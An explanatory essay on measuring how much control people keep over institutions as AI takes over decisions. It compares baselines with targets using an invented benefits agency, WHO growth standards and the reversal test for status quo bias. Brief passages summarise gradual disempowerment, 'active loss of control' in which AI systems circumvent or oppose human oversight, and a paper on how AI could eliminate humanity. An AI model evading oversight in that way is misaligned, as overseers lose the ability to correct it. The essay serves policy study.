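# Measuring human control against a stated target or against the past

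## What is the difference between a baseline and a target?

A baseline and a target are values against which people compare a measurement. A baseline is an earlier value of the same measurement, so the comparison shows how far things have moved. A target is a value that someone has said the measurement should reach or keep, so the comparison shows how far things are from it. Governments use both for unemployment and air quality, for example. More recently, researchers have asked for measurements of how much influence people keep over their own societies as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work and decisions. In that case, comparing with a baseline and comparing with a target can lead to opposite conclusions about the same figure.

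### Why measure human influence?

Much of the interest in measuring human control comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover by machines. On this account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and police has to keep them reasonably content. If AI replaces people in such roles, these systems no longer depend on them, and deliberate steering weakens too. Competition pushes firms and states towards replacing people, and a loss of human influence in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies spend the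 profits of automation on lobbying for laws that favour more of it. Eventually people would be unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the people who would notice the change, organise and resist, so Jedlička expects reversals and open conflict instead of a decline. An indicator would be useful on either view, because it would show a reversal as readily as a decline, and people who want to resist a loss need a way to notice it.

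*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control could be too subtle for anyone to detect before people have already ceded authority. It suggests methods similar to time series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same thing over a long period and so compare it with its past. Kulveit and colleagues also want to know the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, which is a question about levels. They concede that for many of the systems in question "we lack external reference points". Researchers have thus asked for both kinds of comparison but said little about what each should be used for.

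### Influence, control and oversight

Human influence here means the degree to which what people want and decide shapes what an economy, state or culture does. Nobody can observe it directly. Human control is the narrower ability of identifiable people to direct, correct or stop a system or decision process. For example, voters influence a welfare system, while an official who can halt a wrong payment has control over that payment.

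*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more widely. It says a person or group is in control if they can choose goals that are achievable but not certain to happen anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and any statement about it has to specify who holds it and at what level. For example, a minister may control the rules of a benefit while no official controls the outcome of any single claim. The paper adds that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss. A single figure for "human control" therefore covers one group at one level, and readers need to know which group and level it covers.

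Human oversight is a narrower term still, and means that assigned people monitor an AI system and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes it as a safety layer that someone has to set up deliberately. The EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the assigned people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article requires measures in proportion to the risk but does not specify how often anyone must use these abilities.

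A person's presence in a process is little evidence of human control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce risks. A person who rubber-stamps automated outputs doesn't meet that definition, even if every decision requires their approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a related worry that people working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, yet produce work that departs systematically from the values of human-only teams. Human influence would then shrink even though people were still involved in the work.

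This kind of loss of control can happen without an AI system misbehaving. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for effective oversight. Gradual disempowerment mostly involves passive loss of control, and so does the example that follows.

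### An invented benefits agency

An indicator is a number or grade, measured repeatedly, that stands for something harder to observe. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes an indicator as "always approximate only" and in need of interpretation even when it has been assessed accurately. It defines a baseline as the conditions before an intervention, or at the start of a period, against which people can measure change. This definition doesn't imply that the earlier conditions were desirable. The glossary defines a target as an objective, usually a number, on an established indicator. Those responsible generally set it at the beginning and expect to reach it by a certain date with the resources they have. Human influence often has no programme and no obvious beginning, so a target for it may equally be a minimum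 level to maintain or a goal to reach.

Suppose a benefits agency has introduced software that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. An official still signs every decision. To learn how much its officials really decide, the agency samples its files each year and estimates the share of decisions on which an official formed an independent judgement, meaning that the official examined the claim and reached a view that could have differed from the software's. The share was 90 percent in 2016 and is 60 percent in 2026.

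The case is small, but it bears directly on the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues say that officials' discretion helps tie states to human interests, because officials use their own judgement when they apply even a rigid law.

The agency has lost 30 percentage points since the 2016 baseline. The same work by its officials would exceed a parliamentary target of 50 percent by 10 points but fall 20 points short of a target of 80 percent.

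If the 2016 value had instead been 40 percent, perhaps because an overworked staff signed most claims unread, the same 60 percent in 2026 would be a gain of 20 points and could fairly be called progress. The shortfall against the 80 percent target would still be 20 points, because the calculation doesn't use the 2016 value.

| Value in 2016 | Value in 2026 | Change from baseline | Against a 50% target | Against an 80% target |
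|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 30 points down | 10 points above | 20 points short |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points up | 10 points above | 20 points short |

Let *x* be the current value, *b* the baseline and *t* the target. The change from the baseline is *x* − *b*. The distance to the target can be scored in several ways, but the simplest, in raw points, is *x* − *t*, which is negative when the value falls short. The two results have opposite signs exactly when *x* lies between *b* and *t*. A current value of 60 does so if the baseline is 90 and the target is 50, or if the baseline is 40 and the target is 80. The results are identical when *t* equals *b*. So anyone who concludes from the fall from 90 to 60 alone that the agency now has too little human judgement has in effect adopted 90 percent as the target. That choice needs its own justification because, as the philosopher David Hume pointed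 out, no "should" follows from facts alone.

### What each comparison needs, and what it shows

A baseline requires old data, not agreement on values. A trade union and a finance ministry may disagree about whether officials ought to judge every claim and still agree that the share they do judge fell by 30 points. But someone must have sampled the files in 2016, using the same definition of "independent judgement" that the agency uses in 2026. If nobody did, the agency can only try to reconstruct the figure from surviving records, and a benefit that began in 2026 has no earlier records.

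Setting a target requires agreement and doesn't require past data, so the agency could apply an 80 percent target to that new benefit from its first month. But someone has to choose 80 percent over 50 and defend the choice, which renews the dispute between the union and the ministry.

The two comparisons also provide different information. Both versions of the agency in the table are at 60 percent, so the distance to either target is the same for both. Only their histories show that one has been falling by an average of 3 points a year and the other rising by 2. If the fall continues at that pace, the first agency will drop below a 50 percent target by 2030, although it passes comfortably in 2026.

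Direction and speed, on the other hand, do not settle whether a level is adequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the point with a simple formula. They write *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap between them is

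*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may still have enough margin. A gap that has not changed for years may also already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can yet put numbers into it. The same reasoning still applies to the agency. The share of claims that someone properly thinks about might fall from 90 to 60 percent and still include every difficult claim. If the share had instead been 60 percent all decade, it would look stable against its baseline, even though four in ten claims went out each year without anyone having properly thought about them.

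Neither comparison shows why the share fell. The software may have caused the drop, or the agency may have cut its staff and would have skimped on judgement anyway. The OECD glossary treats this question separately, as attribution, and defines the "counterfactual" as the situation that would have prevailed without the intervention. Estimating that situation takes a comparison group or a hypothetical scenario, and a baseline or target can't replace either.

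Readers also can't tell from the percentage alone whether the delegation was a good idea. If the 40 percent of claims decided without independent judgement are routine renewals, officials may have gained time for the hard cases. The delegation is much worse if those claims are refusals to people with complicated illnesses. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the research question of how to tell helpful assistance from a harmful displacement of human influence. Until someone answers it, it would help if the agency published the types of claim alongside the total.

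### Baselines that move

A baseline shows slow change accurately only if it stays fixed. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the phrase "shifting baselines" in 1995 to describe what happens when it moves. As Pauly later explained in The Solutions Journal, each generation judges later change against the world it first encounters and commonly ignores the standards of earlier generations, so a long decline looks short to each of them. A fixed target does not shift this way, because its value does not depend on what anyone remembers as normal.

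The agency could make the same error without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the share dropped by 3 points every year from 2016, and each annual report compared it with the year before. Ten reports in a row would each show a dip of 3 points, and none would show the total loss of 30. An official who joined in 2022, when the share was 72 percent, might think that was normal. With a fixed target of 80 percent, the reports would have shown a shortfall of 2 points in 2020 and a larger one every year after.

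This protection depends on where the target came from. *Changing perceptions*, a feature article from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), notes that a species may look restored against a recent baseline even though it was once far more abundant or widespread. People may then underestimate what recovery should look like, and if they cannot establish the past population, they cannot know whether they have met their targets. An agency that set its first target in 2022 at "the normal level" would have chosen 72 percent.

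## Can facts about the past show how much control people should have?

Facts about the past can support a target for human control, but only together with a judgement about what is worth keeping. David Hume described the gap between facts and such judgements in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). In the moral systems he had read, the author would reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". Hume thought this change was important but hard to notice. An "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, so the author has to explain how it can follow from statements that contain none.

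The invented benefits agency makes it easy to write out an argument of this kind:

1. In 2016, officials formed an independent judgement on 90 percent of claims.
2. Therefore, officials should form an independent judgement on 90 percent of claims today.

The first statement could be true even if the second is false. By the same reasoning, an agency that started at 40 percent should aim for 40 percent, even if it had since improved to 60. The conclusion follows only if someone adds a premise such as "officials should judge the same share of claims as they did in 2016". That premise is also a claim about what should happen, so it needs its own defence.

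The 2016 figure is still relevant. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova quotes a reply from another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson accepts that value judgements may not follow logically from facts, but points out that scientific theories don't follow logically from evidence either. Evidence can still support a theory, and facts about 2016 can likewise support a judgement about what the agency should do now. How well they support it depends on the missing premise.

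### Four candidates for the missing premise

Someone could defend the 2016 level by arguing that it produced good results, that people consented to it, that it is the only level known to be safe, or that people have a right to it.

To defend it by its results, the agency would need to know how many claims it got wrong in 2016 and in 2026, and whether independent judgement caused the difference. It would also have to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment or a month's delay. A real case, Michigan's use of a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims, shows how hard this is. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 cases found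 a 93 percent error rate in fully automated decisions.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, also gives results for cases that the computer had identified and staff had then worked on to some degree. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent. The rate was 93 percent for cases the computer handled alone, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed. Few people would want to restore a level of human involvement for its results if nearly half of the decisions were wrong. In 72 percent of the reversals, the problem involved quarterly wage information that the agency had averaged, and an official who works from the same averages can easily repeat the computer's mistake.

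Showing consent requires a record that someone asked, such as a law that fixed the share or a consultation in which people saw the figure and some alternatives. Claimants in 2016 probably didn't know how many files anyone read, and they can't have agreed to something they didn't know about. Even informed consent would only show that 90 percent was acceptable at the time. The same people might accept 60 percent today in return for faster payments.

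The argument from safety requires a long record without serious harm at 90 percent, and some reason to think it still applies to today's software and caseload. Earth scientists argue similarly when they treat the Holocene, the mild epoch in which civilisations developed, as a safe state for the planet. To single out 90 percent, the argument also requires that no other level has a good record. The invented agency passed through every level in between as it fell from 90 to 60 percent, so if those years went well, 90 percent is not the only level known to be safe.

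The argument is stronger for a whole society, because the harm may come late. Kulveit and colleagues expect the feedback that now encourages human influence to start breaking down once AI begins to displace people. If so, a few years without harm at a lower level of control would be weak evidence of safety. Someone would still have to judge how much benefit people should give up to avoid a risk of unknown size. Without that judgment, the preference for 90 percent may just be attachment to the familiar, which the reversal test is meant to detect.

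A right to human judgement would need the support of a law, a court ruling or a moral argument. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that US Representative Sander Levin said Michigan's fully automated fraud findings had violated federal law. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes researchers' fears that other states will cut human review of fraud charges, in breach of federal due process requirements, which protect people from unfair treatment by the government. If claimants have such a right, the 2016 figure is irrelevant, because each claimant holds the right individually. A person would have to judge every accusation of fraud, not just 90 percent of them, even in an agency that had never employed anyone to check. The same right might require no human judgement for a routine renewal that nobody disputes.

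So each of these premises, if true, could justify a target, but not necessarily one of 90 percent.

### How children grow and how they should grow

When the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its growth charts for young children, it openly moved from describing how children grow to saying how they should grow. In 1995 a WHO expert committee had distinguished between a growth reference and a growth standard. People can use a reference to compare populations, but they should not infer from it what the differences mean. A standard includes a desirable target and, in the committee's words, "thus involves a value judgement" (quoted in *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition*).

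In practice, people confuse what is usual with what should be. Berkley (2019), in *Measuring growth*, notes that "normal" growth can mean how children usually grow or how they should grow. *From growth charts to growth status* adds that people use growth charts to screen for poor growth as if every chart showed optimal growth, although only some are meant to.

The chart that WHO replaced was a reference, built from the measurements of children in the United States. About 100 countries used it in their national programmes. Its figures for the first two years came mostly from formula-fed infants. *Comparison of the World Health Organization (WHO) Child Growth Standards* (de Onis, Onyango and colleagues, 2006) checked it against a sample of healthy breastfed infants, who seemed to fall behind from the age of two months even though they were growing well. This apparent lag affected the advice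 that mothers received about breastfeeding.

For the new standards, published in 2006, researchers looked for children with nothing to hold back their growth. They worked in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States between 1997 and 2003. According to *The WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study* (2004), they chose communities that were well enough off for children to grow well. They accepted babies from single births who were born at term, had no significant illness, and had mothers who didn't smoke and followed the study's feeding recommendations. They visited each newborn at home 21 times over two years and also measured a separate group of older children.

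*Enrolment and baseline characteristics in the WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study* (Lartey, Bhandari and colleagues, 2006) reports that about 83 percent of the 13,741 subjects screened for the follow-up from birth were ineligible. In Brazil, Ghana, India and Oman, the main reason was low socioeconomic status. Of the children who enrolled, 888, or 51 percent, met the feeding and no-smoking criteria. The study team also excluded 69 percent of the 21,510 subjects it screened for the older group. The sample was therefore a poor guide to how children in those countries were growing, but it wasn't meant to show that. The selection criteria contain the value premise that children should grow up in the kind of conditions the criteria require.

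De Onis and colleagues then applied both charts to existing surveys, and the same children produced different counts:

| Survey | Condition | Old reference | WHO standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1996–97 | Stunted (very short for their age) | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| Bangladesh, 1996–97 | Underweight (very light for their age) | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| Dominican Republic, 2002 | Overweight (very heavy for their height) | 6.4% | 8.6% |

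A child counts as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the median for their age. Heights varied less in the WHO sample, so the cut-off moved closer to the median and more children fell below it. In Bangladesh, the underweight rate under the new standard was 2.5 times as high for babies under six months, but slightly lower for older children. After a similar comparison of surveys from ten countries, the DHS Program, which publishes such surveys, advised reporting results by both charts during the changeover so that readers would not mistake a new chart for a change in children's health.

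Some researchers still reject the standard. Sachdev and Borghi (2024) take opposite sides in *Should a single growth standard be used to judge the nutritional status*. Sachdev, a paediatrician in New Delhi, objects that the Indian children in its sample came from roughly the richest 1 to 2 percent of the population, which makes the standard an unreasonable target for poor families. Growth charts based on Indian children would halve the country's count of growth failure. Borghi, of WHO, replies that comparing poor children with other poor children hides how far they are from their potential and weakens the pressure to improve their lives. They also disagree about biology, but much of the dispute is about what a growth chart is for. *Development of a New Growth Standard for Breastfed Chinese Infants* cites a survey in which 125 of 180 countries had adopted the WHO standards and 30 had declined.

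The benefits agency could copy WHO's method by finding offices where officials have the time, training and authority to disagree with the software, and using the share of claims they judge independently as its target. This assumes that all officials should work under such conditions. Unlike children, who don't choose their height, well-supported officials may choose to leave routine renewals to the software. The target would then partly reflect their own opinion of how much human judgement is enough.

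### Is a baseline neutral?

Some critics would say that the baseline was never purely factual, because someone chose to count independent judgements rather than waiting times. Measured by waiting times, the same decade might look like steady progress. Wording can also imply a judgement. People don't usually call a change "erosion" unless they regret it, yet even Jedlička, who criticises the gradual disempowerment thesis, summarises it as an "erosion of human influence".

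Alexandrova calls statements of this type "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. An example is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being, because nobody can measure well-being without first deciding what it means to live well. Kulveit and colleagues also make a mixed claim when they predict a breakdown of the mechanisms that encourage "human influence and flourishing". The agency makes one too if it reports that software has reduced independent judgement, since it must have decided how closely an official has to look at a claim before the judgement counts as independent.

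The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgements out of science. One way is to make every claim conditional, such as "if independent judgement means this, then it fell by 30 points." Alexandrova objects that researchers must still choose which definition to use, because the public disagrees about definitions and there are too many to test them all. Researchers also can't leave the choice to philosophers or politicians at the start, because new value questions come up throughout a study. For example, if an official had read the software's recommendation before opening the file, the agency's auditors would have to decide whether the official's judgement still counted as independent.

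Instead, Alexandrova suggests stating the value judgements openly, checking whether the result holds when people make those judgements differently, and consulting the people concerned if it doesn't. The agency could count the files that officials opened, the files they spent at least five minutes on, and the files on which they recorded a view before seeing the recommendation. The choice of definition would hardly matter if all three counts fell, but it would matter a great deal if only one did. The choice has mattered in research on well-being, where a 2010 study found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Her example of consultation is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which published its proposed measures of well-being between 2010 and 2012 and asked the public what was missing.

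The critics are right that values affect the choice of baseline. But people can agree that independent judgement is worth tracking even if they disagree about how much is enough.

### When a value judgement looks like a finding

The opposite mistake is to present a value judgement as a scientific result. Alexandrova warns of "inattention", when researchers don't notice the values in their own work, and "imposition", when they adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. A UK Treasury economist treated a disputed choice about values as a matter of definition by insisting to a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply "what evaluation means".

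WHO was open about its aims but not always careful in its wording. In its summary of the standards, it calls them "the best description of physiological growth" for children under five, although the researchers had selected the children partly by a standard of how parents ought to care for them. Combining six countries into one chart also required a judgement. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls average lengths at the six sites "virtually identical", but the researchers had accepted differences of up to half a standard deviation from the overall average, a margin that Sachdev considers arbitrary. In 37 percent of the comparisons, the difference was more than 0.2 standard deviations, which is as much as nutrition programmes in poor areas typically achieve. Borghi regards the differences as small. More measurements alone wouldn't settle this, because it depends on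 how large a difference must be to matter.

Reports on human control could easily contain the same mistake. Suppose a study found that the agency wrongly refuses 2 percent of claims when officials judge at least 80 percent of them, and 4 percent when they judge fewer. A headline that "the safe level of human judgement is 80 percent" would depend both on that result and on someone's decision that wrongly refusing 2 percent of claims is tolerable and 4 percent is not, but it would sound like the study's result alone.

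## Is preferring the past level of human control a bias?

Someone who thinks the benefits agency should return to 90 percent may have good reasons, or may just be attached to the level they knew first. People often prefer an option because they already have it, which economists and psychologists call status quo bias. Philosophers have devised a test for this bias, and a preference for the 2016 figure fails it unless someone can explain what was special about that figure.

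### How an old figure affects a new decision

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one question, the student was a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and farmers during a shortage. Every student saw the same information about how much water each side needed, but the question had three versions, which differed in how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought.

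| Town's earlier allocation (acre-feet) | Students | Average allocation they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 67 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 61 | 200,000 |

A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the old allocation changed the average choice by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. Only 6 percent of students in the third group chose their predecessor's figure of 300,000 again, but it still raised their answers. Some of this effect may have been sensible, because a previous commissioner might have known something about the town that the question left out.

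Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in real choices of health plans and retirement investments. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with US samples of 311 and 316 people, repeated four of the original questions, but not the water question. It found strong support for the bias in three of the four, the exception being a choice of car colour.

The bias could distort opinions about human control in either direction. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of customers with the reliable supply and 58 percent of those with the unreliable supply chose to keep what they had, while under 6 percent of each group chose the other group's combination. Officials who joined the agency in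 2016 might likewise favour 90 percent, while those who joined in 2026 might favour 60 percent.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, so they need a way to tell inappropriate preferences from reasonable ones. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people expect its overall consequences to be bad, but few of them would welcome a safe technology for lowering intelligence either. These people must think the present level happens to be better than any level slightly above or below it.

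The test has four steps:

1. Take a quantity that can vary continuously, and a proposal to move it in one direction that someone thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same person about moving it in the opposite direction.
3. If the person thinks that would be bad too, ask why no change to the quantity could improve matters.
4. If the person has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

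The third step puts the burden of proof on the person who defends the present value. Bostrom and Ord justify this by arguing that few values are local optima, meaning values better than those just to either side. If we plot how good the overall consequences are at each value of the quantity, the curve typically rises over some stretches and falls over others, with only a few peaks. Everywhere else, a small step in one direction or the other makes things better. It would be a coincidence if the value that history happened to produce were one of the peaks.

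Failing the test is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it, because coincidences occur. The test also covers only consequences. Someone who believes that every claimant accused of fraud has a right to a human decision can hold that view whatever the curve looks like.

Bostrom and Ord wrote the test for present values, but their reasoning applies equally to a past value such as the agency's 90 percent from 2016. There is no more reason to expect a peak at that level than at today's.

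### What makes 90 percent right?

Suppose a former official says that 60 percent is too little human judgement, but that 100 percent would also be worse than 90. At 100 percent, officials would spend hours on renewals that nobody disputes while sick claimants waited for their money. This view is plausible, but it doesn't single out 90 percent. If *V*(90) is higher than both *V*(60) and *V*(100), and *V* has no sudden jumps, the best value lies between 60 and 100. It could be 75 or 97. To defend 90, the official would have to compare it with values such as 85 and 95, and few people have a view about that. Bostrom and Ord likewise note that their test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

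The official might have a good answer. Perhaps one claim in ten was a routine renewal in 2016, so 90 percent was the share that needed thought. In that case, the real aim is to judge every claim that isn't routine, and the right share would drop to 80 percent if renewals grew to a fifth of claims.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and nearly everyone would agree to use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Nobody would poison the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any accident, so anyone who welcomes the gain in the story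 has a strong reason to welcome it in ordinary life.

The story works because "status quo" can mean either the current value of a quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These are usually the same, but in this story they differ. The person also has to judge the outcome all things considered, so the answer already accounts for risks and the drawbacks of change.

Suppose a recession in 2016 had brought so many claims that the agency's officials could judge only 80 percent of them. Suppose the agency then redesigned its case files so that officials could understand claims faster, which kept the share at 90 percent. When the recession ended, the share would rise to 100 percent unless the agency went back to the old files. Hardly anyone would bring back worse files to keep the figure at 90, so the new files would have been a good idea even without the recession. This doesn't prove that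 100 percent is best, though. Officials could stop at 90 percent and spend the time they save on the hardest claims, which might improve on 2016 without changing the percentage.

### The cost of change and duties to people alive now

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons for keeping something at its present level: transition costs, duties to particular people, adaptation and risk. They conclude that none of these succeeds for intelligence, but human control is a different case.

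The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right to avoid the cost of switching. But for the agency, the cost of switching is a reason to keep whatever level of human control it has at the time. That level was 90 percent in 2016 and is 60 percent in 2026, when going back would mean hiring and training officials. Bostrom and Ord add that people easily overstate such costs, which they pay once, while the benefits of switching continue.

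Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, separates the trouble of changing the status quo from the status quo itself. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road and to supply new signs and vivid memories of driving there. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left under those conditions. Anyone who would refuse a similar offer to change the agency's 90 percent needs a reason other than the trouble of changing it.

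The defence from duties to particular people assumes that people should benefit those who will exist anyway, but have no duty to create happier people. On this view, people may have no reason to turn themselves into a very different kind of person, even one with a better life. A society that delegated most of its decisions might raise children who were content never to decide anything, and their contentment would give people alive today no reason to hand over control. But this does little to defend the agency's old figure, because the agency's present claimants would gain from faster payments and suffer from wrongful refusals.

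### Was the old level a working part?

The strongest argument for preferring the past level of human control is that institutions may have served people because they needed people. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about hearts, that the average human heart is probably about the right size for the average body because natural selection would have weeded out a much worse ratio.

The gradual disempowerment thesis describes this dependence on people, and at the agency it would have worked through the officials. If they thought a rule was cruel, they could apply it leniently, delay it or refuse, and a minister who expected this had a reason not to write the rule. This worked as long as the government could not do without the officials, even if nobody had designed the arrangement and they were no wiser than software. The high level of human judgement in 2016 was therefore part of what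 kept the agency useful to claimants. If software replaced the officials, each decision might be as accurate as before, but ministers would have less to fear from a bad rule. The harm would come later, through the rules, so it would not be visible in the agency's early error rates.

This explains why a large reduction could be bad even if an increase would bring no benefit. Once the agency can't function without its officials, involving them in more claims costs more but puts little further pressure on ministers.

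The argument is weaker as a defence of one exact figure. Bostrom and Ord say that a defence from adaptation works only if the quantity plays the same role as before, the trade-offs are unchanged, selection had time to find the best value, and selection favoured what is good for people. Software has changed the trade-offs by offering a faster and cheaper alternative to human judgement, which used to be the only option. Agencies were never run at both 85 and 95 percent, so selection could not have found the better value. And governments can survive by exploiting their people as well as by serving them. So the argument supports keeping enough human involvement that an institution can't do without people, but that level might be well below 90 percent.

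Restoring the old percentage might not bring back the same protection for claimants either. In 2016 the agency needed its officials because nothing else could do their work. If parliament ordered a return to 90 percent in 2030, the officials would be there because the law required it, and a later parliament could dismiss them without interrupting payments. A legal requirement may protect claimants well, but it works differently from the agency's earlier dependence on its officials.

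Researchers could test the argument by comparing agencies that make equally accurate decisions but stopped needing their staff at different times. The argument would gain support if rules grew harsher, or complaints took longer to change anything, in the years after an agency stopped needing its staff. If the rules continued to suit claimants just as well, elections or courts had probably been protecting claimants all along. States that live on oil revenue and need little tax would offer another comparison, though they differ from other states in many ways.

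### If lost control is hard to regain

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to leave things as they are. Bostrom and Ord point out that an uncertain change may turn out much better than expected as well as much worse. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Delegating decisions to software may even reduce some risks, for instance if the software detects mistakes that tired officials miss.

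The balance changes if people can undo a mistake in one direction but not in the other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that moving from 90 to 60 percent is harmful, and that the agency would find out after a year. If the move is harmless, it brings a benefit of 1 unit a year for 20 years. If it is harmful, it costs 12 units a year for as long as it lasts. The expected results are:

- if the agency can go back after one year: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 12 = 16.8 units
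- if it can never go back: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 12 × 20 = −6 units

The chance of harm is the same in both cases, but the move is worth making only if the agency can reverse it. On the same invented numbers, if the agency could spend a year watching a similar agency and delegate only if that went well, it could expect 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 units. The danger of losing control for good is therefore a reason to learn first and move slowly, but not to stay at 90 percent forever.

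There are reasons to expect too little human judgement to be harder to correct than too much. Officials who rarely judge a claim lose the skill, and their successors may never acquire it. In a whole society, people need some influence to demand back what they have lost. By contrast, an agency that uses too much human judgement can delegate more claims the next year. But too much can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Nobody can undo the harm to a claimant who waited months for money, and a union agreement could make a high level of human involvement hard to reduce.

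The agency could gather evidence by turning the software off in one office for a week each year and recording how many claims the officials judged, and how well. If the officials did worse each year, the loss of control would be getting harder to undo. Steady performance would suggest that it was not. Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings shows that correction is possible, but people outside that agency, including a member of Congress, could still press for change. A society in which people had lost influence everywhere might have no such outsiders. Jedlička predicts that people would organise and resist, which implies that many losses will prove reversible. A record of successful reversals would therefore weaken the case for caution.

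### Objections to the test

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it creates. Clarke also thinks that they overlook one way to meet that burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The test is hard to apply to human control because it needs a single quantity that can go up or down. The agency's percentage is inadequate because it doesn't show which claims people judge. Judging 90 percent of claims, including every disputed refusal, is very different from judging 90 percent and leaving the disputed refusals to software, so the agency could become much better or worse while the figure stayed the same. For a whole society, there is no agreed scale for judging whether slightly more human influence would be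 an improvement. People could still use the test on a proposed target, to expose an unexplained attachment to a particular number.

Other critics object to the burden of proof. People who wanted action on climate change had to show that the warming was real, so it seems odd that people who doubt a hypothetical technology should have to justify the present. This is a good objection when the proposal is distant, such as radical enhancement of the human mind. It is weaker against delegating decisions to software, which is already happening and has measurable effects. It also gives neither side at the agency a lasting advantage, because the supporters of software were proposing a change in 2016 and the supporters of 90 percent are proposing one in 2026.

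*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends the inclination towards the status quo, arguing that such innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true of caution in general, but the same inclination would lead an official who joined in 2026 to defend 60 percent, so the agency can't use it to decide which level to preserve.

### Keeping valuable things that already exist

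In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) accepts the word "bias" but still defends keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their relationship to it, and not only for how much value it contains. Cohen also suggests that people must accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

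Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. Job loses his children and his wealth, and God later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Even if the second family is just as good as the first, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first. Nebel concludes that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational if Cohen is right. Someone given the reversal test can reply that a change in either direction would destroy something valuable that exists now. Nebel considers this only a partial defense of the preference, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss. The argument also doesn't protect an existing injustice, which has no value to preserve.

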